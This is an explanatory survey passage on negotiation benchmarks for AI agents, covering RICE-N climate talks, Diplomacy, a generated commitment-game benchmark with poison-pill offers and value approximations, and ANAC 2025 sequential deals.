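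### Minimum climate targets in RICE-N

*AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2022) introduced RICE-N, a simulation in which programs trained by reinforcement learning govern fictional regions of the world. Every five simulated years, the regions negotiate, and then each decides how much to save, what to trade, what tariffs to charge and what share of its emissions to cut (its mitigation rate). A rate of 50 per cent halves the emissions from a region's economic activity but leaves it with less to invest. Every region benefits from lower temperatures, so each has an incentive to leave the cuts to the others.

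In the basic protocol, every region makes every other region an offer that names a minimum mitigation rate for each of the two. The recipient accepts or rejects it. Suppose there are three regions, A, B and C, and rates go from 0 to 90 per cent in steps of ten. The recipients reject three of the six offers. The other three are as follows:

| Offer | Minimum for the proposer | Minimum for the recipient | Response |
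|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 30% | 20% | Accepted |
| C to A | 40% | 50% | Accepted |
| B to C | 40% | 10% | Rejected |

The simulator sets each region's minimum to the highest one it has agreed to. A has agreed to minimums of 30 and 50 per cent, so its minimum is 50. B's is 20 and C's is 40. The simulator then applies an action mask, which removes lower rates from each region's choices. A can still choose 50, 60, 70, 80 or 90 per cent, but it cannot choose 40 even if that would now suit it better.

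B has made a poor deal in this example. It accepted a minimum of 20 per cent in return for A's 30, but A's deal with C raises A's minimum to 50 anyway. B could have refused and still benefited. It could not have known this, because all the regions respond at the same time. The minimums apply to the next set of decisions, and the regions negotiate again five years later.

Zhang, Williams and colleagues acknowledge that masks are less realistic than agreements that regions can break, since no central authority enforces climate treaties. RICE-N can also run without masks, in which case regions see who has broken an agreement and can respond with higher tariffs.

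Entrants to the associated competition designed negotiation protocols, which the organisers scored on global temperature and economic output. *AI4GCC* (Wozny, Renting and colleagues, 2023) describes an entry based on climate clubs. Regions propose mitigation levels and must meet the highest one they accept. Those with the same level form a club and charge tariffs on imports from regions that mitigate less.

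The simulated temperature rose by 4.43°C over a century without negotiation, by 2.09°C with binding clubs, and by 3.20°C when regions could agree to a level and then defect. Allowing defection therefore eliminated nearly half of the improvement. This comparison may exaggerate the need for masks, because the team found that RICE-N's tariffs did not affect the regions' rewards as expected, so defectors may have faced too little punishment.

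The version with defection gave the better balance between climate and economic output. Wozny and colleagues still recommended binding clubs because they thought the simulator understated the economic damage from the extra warming. The competition's global scores do not reflect how mitigation costs are divided among regions. In 40 runs of the version with defection, Wozny and colleagues found that regions with less advanced technology tended to pay more for mitigation (a correlation of −0.4).

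### Negotiating skill and the rest of the game

Final results in Diplomacy and RICE-N don't isolate negotiating skill, because they also depend on a player's other decisions and, in Diplomacy, on which power the player is assigned. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, Wongkamjan and colleagues found that playing France instead of Russia, the median power, added 2.8 supply centres. The most useful form of communication added 0.2, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

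Final scores in Duffy and colleagues' Diplomacy harness also don't isolate the effect of negotiation. Devstral-Small won three games out of ten with the basic prompt and nine out of ten with one that urged it to attack, although the prompt change mainly concerned tactics. Without communication, o3 beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points. With communication, the difference was only 0.65 points and could easily have been chance. Duffy and colleagues suspect that good relations with its neighbours made o3 reluctant to take their territory, but the change in the final score isn't enough to confirm this.

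Researchers can partly separate the two skills by holding the rest of the game constant. BANDANA gave every entrant the same tactical module, and in Kramár and colleagues' work, agents with and without contracts chose moves the same way. Duffy and colleagues also replayed a single round of talks many times from the same position, in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy. This removes the effect of later tactics, but Duffy and colleagues measured only whether the other powers said they felt less hostile, not whether those powers then ordered different moves.

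In RICE-N, each region's program learns to negotiate, save, trade and set tariffs at the same time, and the competition scores the combined result for the whole world. A protocol can therefore score well either because it helps regions reach better agreements or because its masks and tariffs push them towards better choices regardless of what they would have negotiated.

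## A generator of commitment games: rules, protocol and exact solution

In Diplomacy and RICE-N, a player's result depends on its tactics or economic policy as well as its agreements. In the benchmark that Benac and colleagues at Harvard published in March 2026 and revised in May, players only make deals, and the deals alone determine the payoffs. A program generates thousands of artificial games on demand, and some larger games come from documents that people wrote for a climate role-play.

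### The commitment state and the payoffs

Each player has a list of actions it could commit to. The commitment state C is a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each player and a column for each action. Every entry starts at 0. A deal can change a 0 to a 1, but nothing can change it back. There are no degrees of commitment, so a game in which a country could agree to cut emissions by either 30 or 50 per cent would need two separate actions.

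Each goal has a list of required actions, which may belong to several players. The goal's satisfaction, S, is a number from 0 to 1. For a linear goal, S is the share of the required actions that are in place. For an all-or-nothing goal, S is 1 if all the required actions are in place and 0 otherwise.

Each goal has a utility for each player, which can be positive, negative or zero, so one player may want a goal that another wants to prevent. The utilities form a matrix G, with a row for each goal and a column for each player. A player's payoff is the sum of its utility for each goal multiplied by that goal's satisfaction. In matrix notation, R = GᵀS(C), where S(C) lists the satisfaction of every goal and R lists the payoff of every player. Anyone can calculate R at any point, but the players receive their payoffs only after the last turn.

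The flood barrier example fits this form. The rules have no separate entry for the cost of an action, but it can be expressed as a goal with negative utility that requires only that action.

| Goal | Required actions | Utility to A | Utility to B | Utility to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood barrier (all-or-nothing) | All three sections | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Cost of A's section | A's section | −4 | 0 | 0 |
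| Cost of B's section | B's section | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Cost of C's section | C's section | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Right of way | B's grant to C | 0 | −6 | 5 |

After A and B commit to their sections, the satisfaction values from top to bottom are 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the payoffs are −4, −4 and 0. If C then builds its section in return for the right of way, all five values are 1 and the columns add up to 8, 2 and 13, as before.

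Because commitments never disappear, a goal's satisfaction can never fall. A player can lose points only through goals that it values negatively, but it has no veto over these. If two players agree on actions that complete a goal worth −20 to a third, the third loses 20 points even if it has refused every offer. Unlike C at the flood barrier, a player in these games therefore can't stay safe by staying out of the talks.

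### Seven adjustable properties

The generator fills in the goals, required actions and utilities at random, within limits the researcher sets. The table shows the seven properties a researcher can adjust and the settings Benac and colleagues used.

| Property | What it controls | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Number of players, goals and actions | 10 players and 15 goals, with 1 or 2 actions per player in small games and 5 in large ones |
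| Incentive alignment | How far players want the same things | More cooperative or more adversarial |
| Payoff structure | Balance of gains and losses | Balanced, mostly gains (−8 to 30) or mostly losses (−30 to 8) |
| Goal complexity | Number of actions a goal requires | Zipf exponent of 1.6 or 3.0 |
| Goal non-linearity | Share of all-or-nothing goals | 0, 15, 30 or 50 per cent |
| Preference structure | How closely utilities for different goals are related | 5 or 15 underlying factors |
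| Poison pills | Whether the game includes deceptive offers | Absent, or added to games with mostly losses |

Even the cooperative games give players some opposed interests, and even the adversarial ones leave room for deals that benefit both sides.

The Zipf exponent controls how quickly goals become rarer as they require more actions. With an exponent of 1.6, goals that require two actions are about a third as common as goals that require one. With an exponent of 3.0, they are an eighth as common, so most goals are simple.

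The underlying factors work like a general political outlook, which might explain a voter's views on taxes, schools and pensions. With 15 goals, a player's utility for one goal better predicts its utilities for the others if five factors generate the utilities than if 15 do.

Benac and colleagues identify the share of all-or-nothing goals as a main source of difficulty. Each action towards a linear goal changes payoffs immediately and visibly. With an all-or-nothing goal, a player may have to accept a lower payoff for several turns before it gains anything, and until then its current payoff is a poor guide to whether the plan is working.

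The researchers varied five properties of the games, using two kinds of alignment, four shares of all-or-nothing goals, two levels of complexity, two preference structures and four payoff settings (mostly losses with a poison pill and mostly losses without one count as separate settings). They generated 50 games for each of the 128 combinations, or 6,400 for each size of game. They can therefore change one property and average over the others, which isn't possible in Diplomacy because it has a single map and fixed rules.

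### How a turn works

The games can run under various protocols. In the reference protocol that Benac and colleagues supply, players propose in a fixed rotation, each the same number of times. On its turn, a player makes one offer to a partner of its choice. The partner accepts or rejects the offer, and then the next player proposes.

An offer can contain new commitments by the proposer, the partner or both. Each side can add at most k actions per turn, and k is 2 in the generated games. The cap is based on experts' reports to the researchers that real meetings usually produce only a few agreements.

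Even with the cap, the first proposer in a large game has 2,304 possible combinations of partner and offer, including empty offers. Each side of a deal can add none, one or two of its five actions, which gives 1 + 5 + 10 = 16 possibilities per side and 16 × 16 = 256 offers for each of the nine possible partners.

Once proposer p has chosen a partner, it estimates the continuation value, for itself and for the partner, of the state that each possible offer would produce. It discards every offer that would leave the partner worse off than no deal. From the rest, it picks the set of new commitments Δ that maximises its own continuation value, Vₚ(C ⊕ Δ), where C ⊕ Δ is the state after the new commitments. A partner that would neither gain nor lose accepts.

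The partner has little to decide. The proposer knows the partner's utilities and both estimate V the same way, so the proposer never makes an offer the partner would reject. A rejection means only that no acceptable offer exists, and it leaves the commitment state unchanged. Players also cannot send messages, so nobody can bluff, persuade or misjudge the other side's limits.

Choosing the partner requires looking further ahead, because a deal with one player changes what is left to offer the others. The program uses Monte Carlo tree search. From the current state, it simulates many possible continuations in which each proposer makes its best offer to the partner under consideration. It tries partners that have led to good payoffs more often, but it also tries some that it has hardly explored. It then chooses the partner it has tried most often.

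Both steps depend on the accuracy of V. A proposer that misjudges the value of a half-finished goal will make the wrong offers, however thoroughly it searches. In large games the program has to approximate V, and Benac and colleagues designed the benchmark mainly to compare such approximations.

### Solving a small game exactly

In small games, a program can calculate V exactly by backward induction, which means solving the last turn first. After that turn, the value of a state is its payoffs, so the program can evaluate every possible last deal directly.

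For each possible state before the last turn, the solver starts with the payoffs if there is no deal, then checks every partner and every permitted set of new commitments. A deal replaces the best option so far only if the partner gets at least as much as it would by refusing and the proposer gets strictly more than from that option. The option that remains gives every player's value for that state, including players who took no part in the deal. The solver then moves back one turn and repeats the comparison, with these values in place of the final payoffs, until it reaches the start of the game. It needs no tree search because it checks every partner.

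Many sequences of deals lead to the same commitment state, and the solver needs to evaluate each state only once for each turn number. A game with ten players and two actions each has about a million states, and a proposer has at most 144 combinations of partner and offer, which is manageable. With five actions each, there are far too many states to evaluate.

A payoff in this game is worth the same no matter when a player secures it, unlike in Rubinstein's model, where the pie shrinks over time. A player that is sure of a better offer later therefore has no reason to take a worse one now. But it can be sure of that offer only if the player who would make it still has a turn.

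Benac and colleagues compare other methods against the exact payoffs. A method's error is the sum, over all players, of the absolute difference between a player's payoff under that method and its exact payoff. An error of zero means that every player received what it would have if all players had calculated perfectly.

### The poison pill

Some of the generated games contain what Benac and colleagues call a poison pill, a harmful commitment that a proposer attaches to an attractive deal. C did something similar when it asked B for a right of way. The paper's example has two players, here called P and Q. The attractive part, or bait, is an all-or-nothing goal that requires one action from each player and gives 30 to both. The added commitment is a second action by Q, which gives P 10 and lowers Q's payoff by 25.

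| Commitments in place | P | Q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bait only | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Added commitment only | 10 | −25 | −15 |
| Both | 40 | 5 | 45 |

P proposes both together. The bundle would raise Q's payoff from 0 to 5, so a player that looks only at its immediate payoff accepts. Benac and colleagues argue that this is a mistake because Q could refuse and get the bait later without the added commitment. Working through the turns shows that Q can do this only if it makes the pair's last proposal.

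If P makes its offer on the last turn, Q should accept, because it gets 5 by accepting and 0 by refusing. P has no reason to offer the bait alone, since it gets 40 from the bundle and only 30 from the bait.

Suppose Q has one more turn after P's offer. Q can then propose the bait alone, and P will accept because 30 is better than 0. Refusing the bundle is therefore worth 30 to Q, which is 25 more than accepting it, so accepting is an error.

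Suppose instead that P has another turn after Q's. P knows it can get 40 with the bundle on the last turn, so when Q proposes the bait alone, P refuses. Q will end up with 5 whether it accepts the bundle now or later, so accepting now is not a mistake. Further turns only repeat this pattern.

| Proposals left, in order | Q's payoff if it refuses the first bundle | Q's payoff if it accepts | Cost of accepting |
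|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 5 | None |
| P, Q | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| P, Q, P | 5 | 5 | None |
| P, Q, P, Q | 30 | 5 | 25 |

The rotation is fixed, so whichever of the two players comes later always makes the pair's last proposal. The bundle is therefore a trap for Q if Q comes after P, and a poor but acceptable deal if Q comes before P. With ten players the choice is less clear, because Q may need its last turn for a deal with someone else.

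In all four rows of the table, nobody has committed to anything before P's offer. A rule that estimates the continuation value from the commitments alone will therefore give the same estimate in every row, so it must be wrong in some of them. All three simple approximations that Benac and colleagues test are rules of this kind.

Wrongly refusing also lowers payoffs. If Q refuses on the last turn, P gets 0 instead of 40 and Q gets 0 instead of 5, an error of 45 on the researchers' measure. If Q wrongly accepts when it has the last proposal, P gets 40 instead of 30 and Q gets 5 instead of 30, an error of 10 + 25 = 35.

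The measure also gives an error of 35 if P generously proposes the bait alone on the last turn, even though this raises the players' combined payoff from 45 to 60. The exact solution is the result of flawless self-interested play, which can leave the group worse off than less calculating play. Benac and colleagues provide a separate solver for the group's best result. It ignores the turns and sets all the commitments at once to maximise either the sum of the payoffs or their product. Maximising the product favours more equal outcomes. In this example, both versions choose the bait alone, which also raises the product from 200 to 900.

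The trap depends on the cap as well as the order of turns. The bundle requires two new actions from Q, so P cannot propose it if k is 1. P's best acceptable offer on the last turn is then the bait alone, and Q can get 30 whoever proposes last. But Q loses this protection if it has already committed to its half of the bait. P can then offer the other half in exchange for the added commitment. This requires only one new action from each side, and Q will accept because 5 is better than 0. B was in the same position after committing to its section of the flood barrier.

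A person in Q's place might refuse the bundle even on the last turn. In experiments where one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other can only accept or refuse, responders refuse shares below a fifth about half the time. Q's 5 points are 11 per cent of the 45. The exact solver assumes players never refuse out of resentment, so its answer would be a poor guide for P if Q were human.

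### Full information and two-party deals

In the reference protocol, all players know everyone's utilities, the required actions for every goal and the current commitment state. Q can safely refuse the bundle in the second row of the table only because it knows that P values the bait at 30 and will accept it alone. If Q were unsure of this, it would have to weigh a certain 5 against a chance of getting 30, and should refuse only if it thought that chance was better than one in six. Real negotiators often have to guess each other's preferences, and many try to hide their own.

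Only one pair negotiates at a time, and no deal can include a third player. A goal that needs actions from six players therefore takes at least three deals. The flood barrier takes at least two, so somebody has to commit before the barrier is certain. The two-party rule creates some of the exposure that the benchmark is meant to study. It models bilateral meetings reasonably well but is a poorer model of a climate conference's contact groups, where many countries work on one text.

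Benac and colleagues chose these assumptions so that differences in results would come from how a method values partial commitments. The same games could have hidden utilities, several pairs negotiating in parallel, or players that try to maximise the group's total or the lowest individual payoff. Each change alters which behaviour does well, so the researchers advise against comparing scores across set-ups.

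### From position papers to games

The numbers in a generated game do not refer to anything in the world. To get more realistic goals and preferences, Benac and colleagues used position papers from the Harvard Negotiation Challenge, an exercise in which participants play countries in climate talks. The exercise was probably the two-day event on moving away from fossil fuels that the Salata Institute announced in *AI Negotiation Challenge at Harvard* (2025).

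Four people who represented Vietnam at that event describe it in Executive Education Blog's *Navigating COP30*. The exercise simulated the final days of the Belém conference. In the first round, each team responded to the Brazilian presidency's opening declaration with a paper setting out its country's position, alliances and red lines. The four used AI to help with drafting. Such papers plausibly show what a delegation might want, but they are not government policy, and Benac and colleagues do not treat them as such.

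GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model, converted the papers into games. It extracted each country's goals and possible actions, estimated how much the country valued each goal, and identified which actions would advance which goals. It then combined the results for all the countries. To extract the goals, the researchers adapted the method that the Centre of Competence on Humanitarian Negotiation's field manual gives for identifying red lines and bottom lines.

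The resulting games have 22 players and 45 goals and last about 200 turns, or roughly nine proposals per player. Most utilities are positive and most goals are linear, so these games cover only a small part of the generator's range. Their difficulty comes mainly from their size. The utility matrix alone has 45 × 22 = 990 entries, and a language model inferred each one from a few pages of prose.

A language model may convert the same paper differently each time, so Benac and colleagues repeated the conversion and compared the results. The similarity between runs was 0.791 for the goals and 0.960 for the actions, where 1 is a perfect match. These scores cover only the wording of the goals and actions, not the utilities or the links between actions and goals, which determine who gains from a deal.

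The first version of the paper reported checks on both the utilities and the links, based on five runs with the same papers and a fixed list of goals. On average, two runs gave a country exactly the same utility for a goal 57.5 per cent of the time. The links were much less stable. Of all the links between a goal and a particular country's action that appeared in either of two runs, only about 26 per cent appeared in both, even counting paraphrases as matches. The conversion may have improved since, but the revised paper gives no new figures for either.

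If the links still vary this much, two conversions of the same papers can produce games in which different deals are worth making. The games would still be useful for testing whether a method can handle 22 players with conflicting preferences, but a real delegation could not rely on a game's solution to decide which country to approach first.

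## What the generated games show about valuing partial agreements

Benac and colleagues compare three value approximations, which are simple rules for estimating what an incomplete set of commitments is worth. Each rule starts from the payoff a player would get if the game stopped now, but the rules differ in what they add for unfinished goals.

### Three ways to estimate a final payoff

In the formulas below, Rₙ(C) is player n's payoff in commitment state C, S_g(C) is the satisfaction of goal g, and G_gn is n's utility for that goal. The immediate-payoff rule adds nothing for the future:

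V̂ₙ(C) = Rₙ(C)

The upper bound adds the missing part of every goal that the player values positively, as if all of them were certain to be completed:

V̂ₙ(C) = Rₙ(C) + Σ (1 − S_g(C)) × G_gn, summed over all goals with G_gn > 0

A player's upper bound counts good goals in full from the start, so only progress on harmful goals changes it. Because satisfaction can never fall, no deal can raise the bound, and the best deals leave it unchanged.

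The lower bound adds the missing part of harmful goals that other players might complete:

V̂ₙ(C) = Rₙ(C) + Σ (1 − S_g(C)) × G_gn, summed over all credible threats to n

A goal is a credible threat to n if n values it negatively and it would not harm any other player who still has an action to contribute. This excludes threats that others could carry out only by hurting themselves. The lower bound already counts the threatened harm, so a player using it doesn't lower its estimate if it helps to bring that harm about.

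The poison pill shows how the rules differ. P offers a bait worth 30 to Q, bundled with a second commitment that lowers Q's payoff by 25.

| Rule | Q's estimate before the deal | Q's estimate after the deal | Q's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate payoff | 0 | 5 | Accepts |
| Upper bound | 30 | 5 | Rejects |
| Lower bound | −25 | 5 | Accepts |

The −25 is odd, because only Q can perform the harmful action and Q could decline to. But the definition excludes a goal only if it would harm another player who has a pending action. No other player has one here, so the goal counts as a threat. Leaving the goal out would make Q's starting estimate 0, and Q would still accept.

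The definition does matter if P asks for the harmful commitment without any bait. Q's lower bound is −25 both before and after the deal. A partner accepts a deal when it neither gains nor loses, so a program that followed the definition literally would give up 25 points and get nothing in return. If the goal didn't count as a threat, Q's estimate would drop from 0 to −25 and Q would refuse.

Benac and colleagues credit the upper bound with avoiding the trap, which it does by ruling out the bundle regardless of turn order. Refusing the bundle is right when Q makes the pair's last proposal but wrong when P does.

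All three rules also fail on the flood barrier. B can expect a final payoff of 2 once A and B have committed, so starting is worthwhile. But B's immediate payoff falls from 0 to −4 and its upper bound from 12 to 8, so B would refuse to start under either of those rules. B's lower bound stays at −10, because the definition counts the costs of B's own section and of the right of way as threats. Under the lower-bound rule, B would therefore accept, but it would also accept if there were no barrier to gain.

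### Small games compared with exact play

In the small games, errors against exact play were largest when gains and losses were balanced and smallest in games with mostly gains. They were larger when players had more opposed interests, and they generally grew with the share of all-or-nothing goals. Immediate payoff was the most accurate rule in balanced games, and the lower bound was the most accurate in games with mostly gains. The upper bound did best in games with mostly losses, but it clearly beat immediate payoff only when the researchers had added a poison pill. In games with mostly gains, the upper bound's errors were so large that the researchers left it off the chart.

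### Large games compared with acting alone

Exact play isn't available for comparison in the large games, so the researchers compared each rule with a "No Negotiation" baseline. In this baseline, each player looks at the empty commitment state and picks the combination of its own actions that would give it the highest payoff if nobody else acted. All these choices then take effect together. A rule's score is the players' total payoff under that rule minus their total under the baseline.

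In the flood barrier game, nobody would build a section alone, so the baseline total is 0. A completed barrier would score 24, or 23 with the right of way. In other games the baseline is harder to beat, because players take every action that is worthwhile on its own and doesn't need a partner's consent. A negative score means the players would have had a higher total if they had never talked.

The table gives the average scores when 30 per cent of goals are all-or-nothing. Each average covers 200 games, and the figure after ± is its standard error.

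| Interests | Payoffs | Immediate payoff | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Balanced | 12.6 ± 4.0 | −18.0 ± 5.1 | −36.5 ± 9.4 |
| Adversarial | Mostly losses | 7.9 ± 3.4 | 11.3 ± 3.6 | −176.8 ± 12.9 |
| Adversarial | Mostly losses, poison pill | −10.5 ± 3.2 | 12.2 ± 3.1 | −185.9 ± 11.4 |
| Adversarial | Mostly gains | 45.4 ± 4.3 | −312.0 ± 22.8 | 53.4 ± 4.6 |
| Cooperative | Balanced | 11.6 ± 3.0 | −55.5 ± 7.3 | −11.6 ± 4.0 |
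| Cooperative | Mostly losses | 5.4 ± 1.2 | 4.5 ± 1.2 | −0.6 ± 2.0 |
| Cooperative | Mostly losses, poison pill | −2.5 ± 1.3 | 3.7 ± 1.2 | −20.3 ± 2.4 |
| Cooperative | Mostly gains | 3.9 ± 1.1 | −303.8 ± 22.3 | −3.8 ± 1.4 |

The formulas explain most of this pattern. With the lower bound, players respond to gains and ignore any harm they already assume will happen. This does little damage when utilities range from −8 to 30. But when utilities range from −30 to 8, players agree to harm they could have prevented, and in adversarial games they end up far worse off than if they had acted alone.

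Players using the upper bound make the opposite mistake. They respond only to harm, which is sensible when there is little to gain. When most goals are good, the rule gives them no reason to finish any of them. In adversarial games with mostly gains, the upper bound scores −4.6 if every goal is linear and −567.3 if half are all-or-nothing. This is probably because a linear goal gives some reward for each action that happens to be in place, while an all-or-nothing goal gives none until somebody adds the last action.

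Immediate payoff counts both gains and harm, but its main weakness is that it ignores progress toward a goal that is rewarded only on completion. Benac and colleagues argue that it works best in balanced games because it relies least on guesses about later deals. In those games, players using the upper bound may reject deals that would have led to better ones, and players using the lower bound may make sacrifices that nobody reciprocates.

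### How firm the rankings are

Benac and colleagues conclude that no rule is best in every type of game. The table supports this, but it also shows that some rules are riskier than others. Immediate payoff is never more than 23 points behind the best rule, while the lower bound falls as much as 198 points behind and the upper bound as much as 365. In cooperative games, immediate payoff comes first in every setting except the one with poison pills. It is therefore a good choice when the type of game is unknown.

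Some of the leads are small compared with the uncertainty. In adversarial games with mostly losses, the upper bound is 3.4 points ahead of immediate payoff, about the size of either rule's standard error. But these standard errors are for each rule's gap to the baseline, and all the rules played the same games, so a direct comparison could be more precise. The upper bound also leads at all four shares of all-or-nothing goals, by 3.4 to 9.8 points. In adversarial games with mostly gains, the lower bound leads immediate payoff at all four shares too, by 5.5 to 8.0 points, so both leads are probably real, though modest.

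The paper's summary averages over the four shares of all-or-nothing goals, which makes some results look less certain than they are. For example, it reports the upper bound in adversarial games with mostly gains as −260.5 ± 239.9. The figures after ± match the standard deviation of the four averages, so they mainly reflect how much the result changes with the share. The standard errors at the individual shares range from 4 to 27 points.

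The upper bound does well with poison pills partly because they were added to create games that require strict evaluation of deals. In the worked example, the upper bound leads a player to refuse a deal that immediate payoff would lead it to accept. The result shows that a strict rule helps when poison pills are common, but not how common they are in real negotiations.

The comparison also doesn't fully isolate the three rules. In the pseudocode of the paper's first version, the tree search that picks a partner scores the positions it reaches by their current payoffs, whichever rule the players use for offers, so players using the upper or lower bound would still choose partners partly by immediate payoff.

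Benac and colleagues suggest developing methods that identify the type of game during play and adapt to it. This should be fairly easy with full information, since a player can see from the utility matrix whether gains or losses dominate and pick a rule before the first turn. It is harder when players hide their preferences.

### Total payoff and individual interest

Each player in these games tries to maximise its own payoff, but the large-game score is the total payoff for the whole group. In the poison-pill example, P could generously use its last offer to propose the bait alone. This would be an error under the small-game measure but would add 15 points under the large-game measure. A rule could therefore score higher in the large games by being worse at pursuing each player's own interest.

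The same rules tend to win in both the small and the large games, which is encouraging. But the two scores measure different things, which weakens the claim that the large games confirm the results from the small ones.

Like the total at the flood barrier, the large-game score does not show which players gain and which lose. The first version of the paper mentions alternatives, such as the smallest gain of any player or the share of players who end up better off. The average scores are also modest. Immediate payoff averages 12.6 points in balanced adversarial games, or about 1.3 per player, while a single goal can be worth much more.

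Every player in a game also uses the same rule, so the scores measure how well a group does when all its members share that rule. A negotiator choosing its own rule would need to know how that rule performs against players who use others. The upper bound might look better or worse if one cautious player faced nine who considered only their immediate payoffs.

### Two learning methods with little training

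The three rules use a full description of the game. Benac and colleagues also tested two reinforcement-learning methods that learned only from records of play and the final payoffs. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts a program's choices in small steps towards those that earned more. Reward-free exploration (RFE) first has the program try many situations without regard to payoffs. It then trains a model on the recorded games to predict final payoffs, and the program takes the action with the highest predicted payoff.

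PPO and RFE both did worse than acting alone, scoring −46.0 and −44.7 respectively. This is weak evidence against reinforcement learning, because neither method had much chance to learn. Both trained on the same ten five-player games, all balanced and adversarial. PPO had 250 training episodes, an average of 25 per game, and RFE had 100. An episode is one complete play-through and produces payoffs only at the end, which gives the program little indication of which of its many commitments were mistakes. Training both methods took one to two hours on a consumer graphics card.

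A learned negotiator's results can also depend heavily on its training, as de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) found in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*. In their simulated freight market, carriers and shippers negotiate prices, and a matching procedure then decides which of the agreed deals go ahead. One reinforcement-learning program, trained only on isolated two-party talks, won a match 62 per cent of the time as a carrier, but only 16 per cent when shippers were scarce and it had to compete for them. A second program, trained against rivals, kept its match rate above 91 per cent. It still earned less than all eight rival shippers in two of the three market conditions, because some of its inputs in the tournament differed from those in training.

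### Five games from one set of papers

Results from the generated games suggest that the lower bound and immediate payoff should do well on the document-based games and the upper bound badly, because the document-based games are mostly linear and have mostly positive utilities. The scores fit this, with the lower bound 26.6 points above the baseline, immediate payoff 18.9 above, and the upper bound 82.7 below.

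Benac and colleagues produced all five games by converting one set of position papers five times, with the same list of goals. The variation between games therefore comes from differences in the language model's output, so it doesn't show how the rules would perform with other countries, topics or participants.

The lower bound's 7.7-point lead over immediate payoff is also uncertain, since their scores have standard deviations of 9.8 and 7.6 respectively across the five games. Even the lower bound's gain averages only about 1.2 points per player across 22 players. The upper bound's poor result is more convincing, though its size is hard to estimate with a standard deviation of 51.4. These games are a useful check that the rules can run at this scale, but they add only one case to the evidence on which rule is better.

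### Language models in the generated games

No language model negotiates in the revised paper's experiments, though GPT-5.2 helped create the document-based games. The first version of the paper included a language-model negotiator, GPT-5-mini, in those games. On each turn it received the rules, the full utility matrix, the required actions for every goal and the current commitment state. It then named a partner and proposed new commitments for both sides, without any training or worked examples.

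GPT-5-mini finished 2,237 points below the baseline on average, or about 100 points per player, which is far worse than any of the three simple rules. This score reflects invalid responses as well as any poor judgement about what commitments were worth. If the model named an invalid partner, the program picked one at random, and if it proposed too many commitments or used the wrong format, the program substituted an empty offer. Players in the baseline take every action that benefits them on its own, so a group that wastes its turns on empty offers could fall far behind without making any bad deals. The score also comes from one small model that much stronger ones have since overtaken, and the revised paper drops the test.

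No later study appears to have tested a stronger model in these games. In the freight market, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues tested nine language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters against their two strongest conventional programs. The language models did significantly worse in 32 of 36 comparisons and significantly better in none. One, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, won a match only 2.5 per cent of the time because it often exceeded the 90-second limit for a reply. The market tests bargaining over one price at a time, and the matching procedure can discard a deal after both sides have agreed to it, so the results provide little evidence about binding commitments.

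*Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026) cites the benchmark but uses different games, in which five language-model agents negotiate over a regulation for up to 15 turns. On each turn, an agent supports, opposes, concedes, makes a counter-proposal or leaves, and an authority decides whatever remains unresolved at the end. Without structured notes, 314 of 315 runs ended with the authority deciding. The models used their built-in reasoning modes in 135 of these runs, none of which produced an agreement.

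Most runs ended in agreement when each agent kept short private notes on the concessions made by both sides and the issues still open. Giving agents the same notes already written had no effect, so the benefit seems to come from writing them. The notes resemble a commitment state, but the concessions in them aren't binding, so an agent can reverse its position on its next turn. The games also have no numerical payoffs, so Andric can show that keeping a record helps these models reach agreement, but not whether they can tell a good partial agreement from a bad one.

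## ANAC 2025: deals closed one after another

Entrants to the 2025 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), which had earlier run the Diplomacy league, also had to value a set of agreements before it was complete. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026) reports that 142 researchers took part in 42 teams. The entries it describes use hand-written rules, search or reinforcement learning, so the results below are for conventional programs, not language models.

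### One buyer and several sellers

In the Automated Negotiation League, one program acts as the centre agent and bargains with several edge agents, one after another. The two agents in each negotiation alternate offers for a limited number of rounds, and either can walk away. The centre agent then moves on, and its earlier deals remain binding. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2025* (2025) gives the centre agent a utility between 0 and 1 for the whole combination of deals, while an edge agent's utility depends only on its own deal. Each agent knows only its own preferences.

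In one of the organisers' scenarios, a buyer wants 10 units and meets four sellers, who each prefer to sell 4 and can sell up to 5. The buyer's utility is 1 for exactly 10 units and falls gradually if it buys more or fewer. Suppose it falls by 0.1 per unit, the buyer already has 7 units from the first two sellers, and the third will sell it 5 or nothing. If the buyer accepts, it ends with 12 units and a utility of 0.8. If it refuses, the result depends on the fourth seller.

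| Deal with the fourth seller | Final quantity | Buyer's utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 0.7 |
| 5 units | 12 | 0.8 |
| 4 units | 11 | 0.9 |
| 3 units | 10 | 1.0 |

If the buyer has a 20 per cent chance of getting 3 units, a 40 per cent chance of 4 and a 40 per cent chance of no deal, refusing is worth 0.84 on average, so the buyer should refuse. If those chances are instead 10, 30 and 60 per cent, refusing is worth 0.79 and the buyer should take the 5 units.

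A seller's place in the sequence matters too. If the fourth seller made the same offer of 5 units, the buyer would accept, because 0.8 is better than 0.7 and no other sellers are left. According to ANAC, a seller is in a stronger position when it comes last, as C was at the flood barrier.

Early deals are less risky in another scenario, where a job hunter negotiates salary and office days with several employers. The job hunter's final utility is that of its best deal, so accepting an early deal can never lower it.

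### What to assume about later deals

Aydoğan and colleagues divide the entrants by their assumptions about the future. Pessimistic agents value each deal as if no others will follow, much like Benac and colleagues' immediate-payoff rule. In the example, a pessimistic buyer compares 0.8 with 0.7 and accepts the offer of 5 units. An optimistic buyer assumes everything will go to plan, so it expects to buy exactly 3 units from the fourth seller and refuses the 5 units. Contingent agents base their decision on the probabilities they assign to later deals.

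Looking ahead takes a lot of computation because the number of combinations multiplies with each opponent. Each of the four sellers can sell between 0 and 5 units, which gives 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations. Florijn, Mohammad and Baarslag (2025) calculate in *Automated Negotiation League 2025* that there are a million combinations with 100 possible outcomes per negotiation and three opponents, and a million billion with 1,000 outcomes and five opponents.

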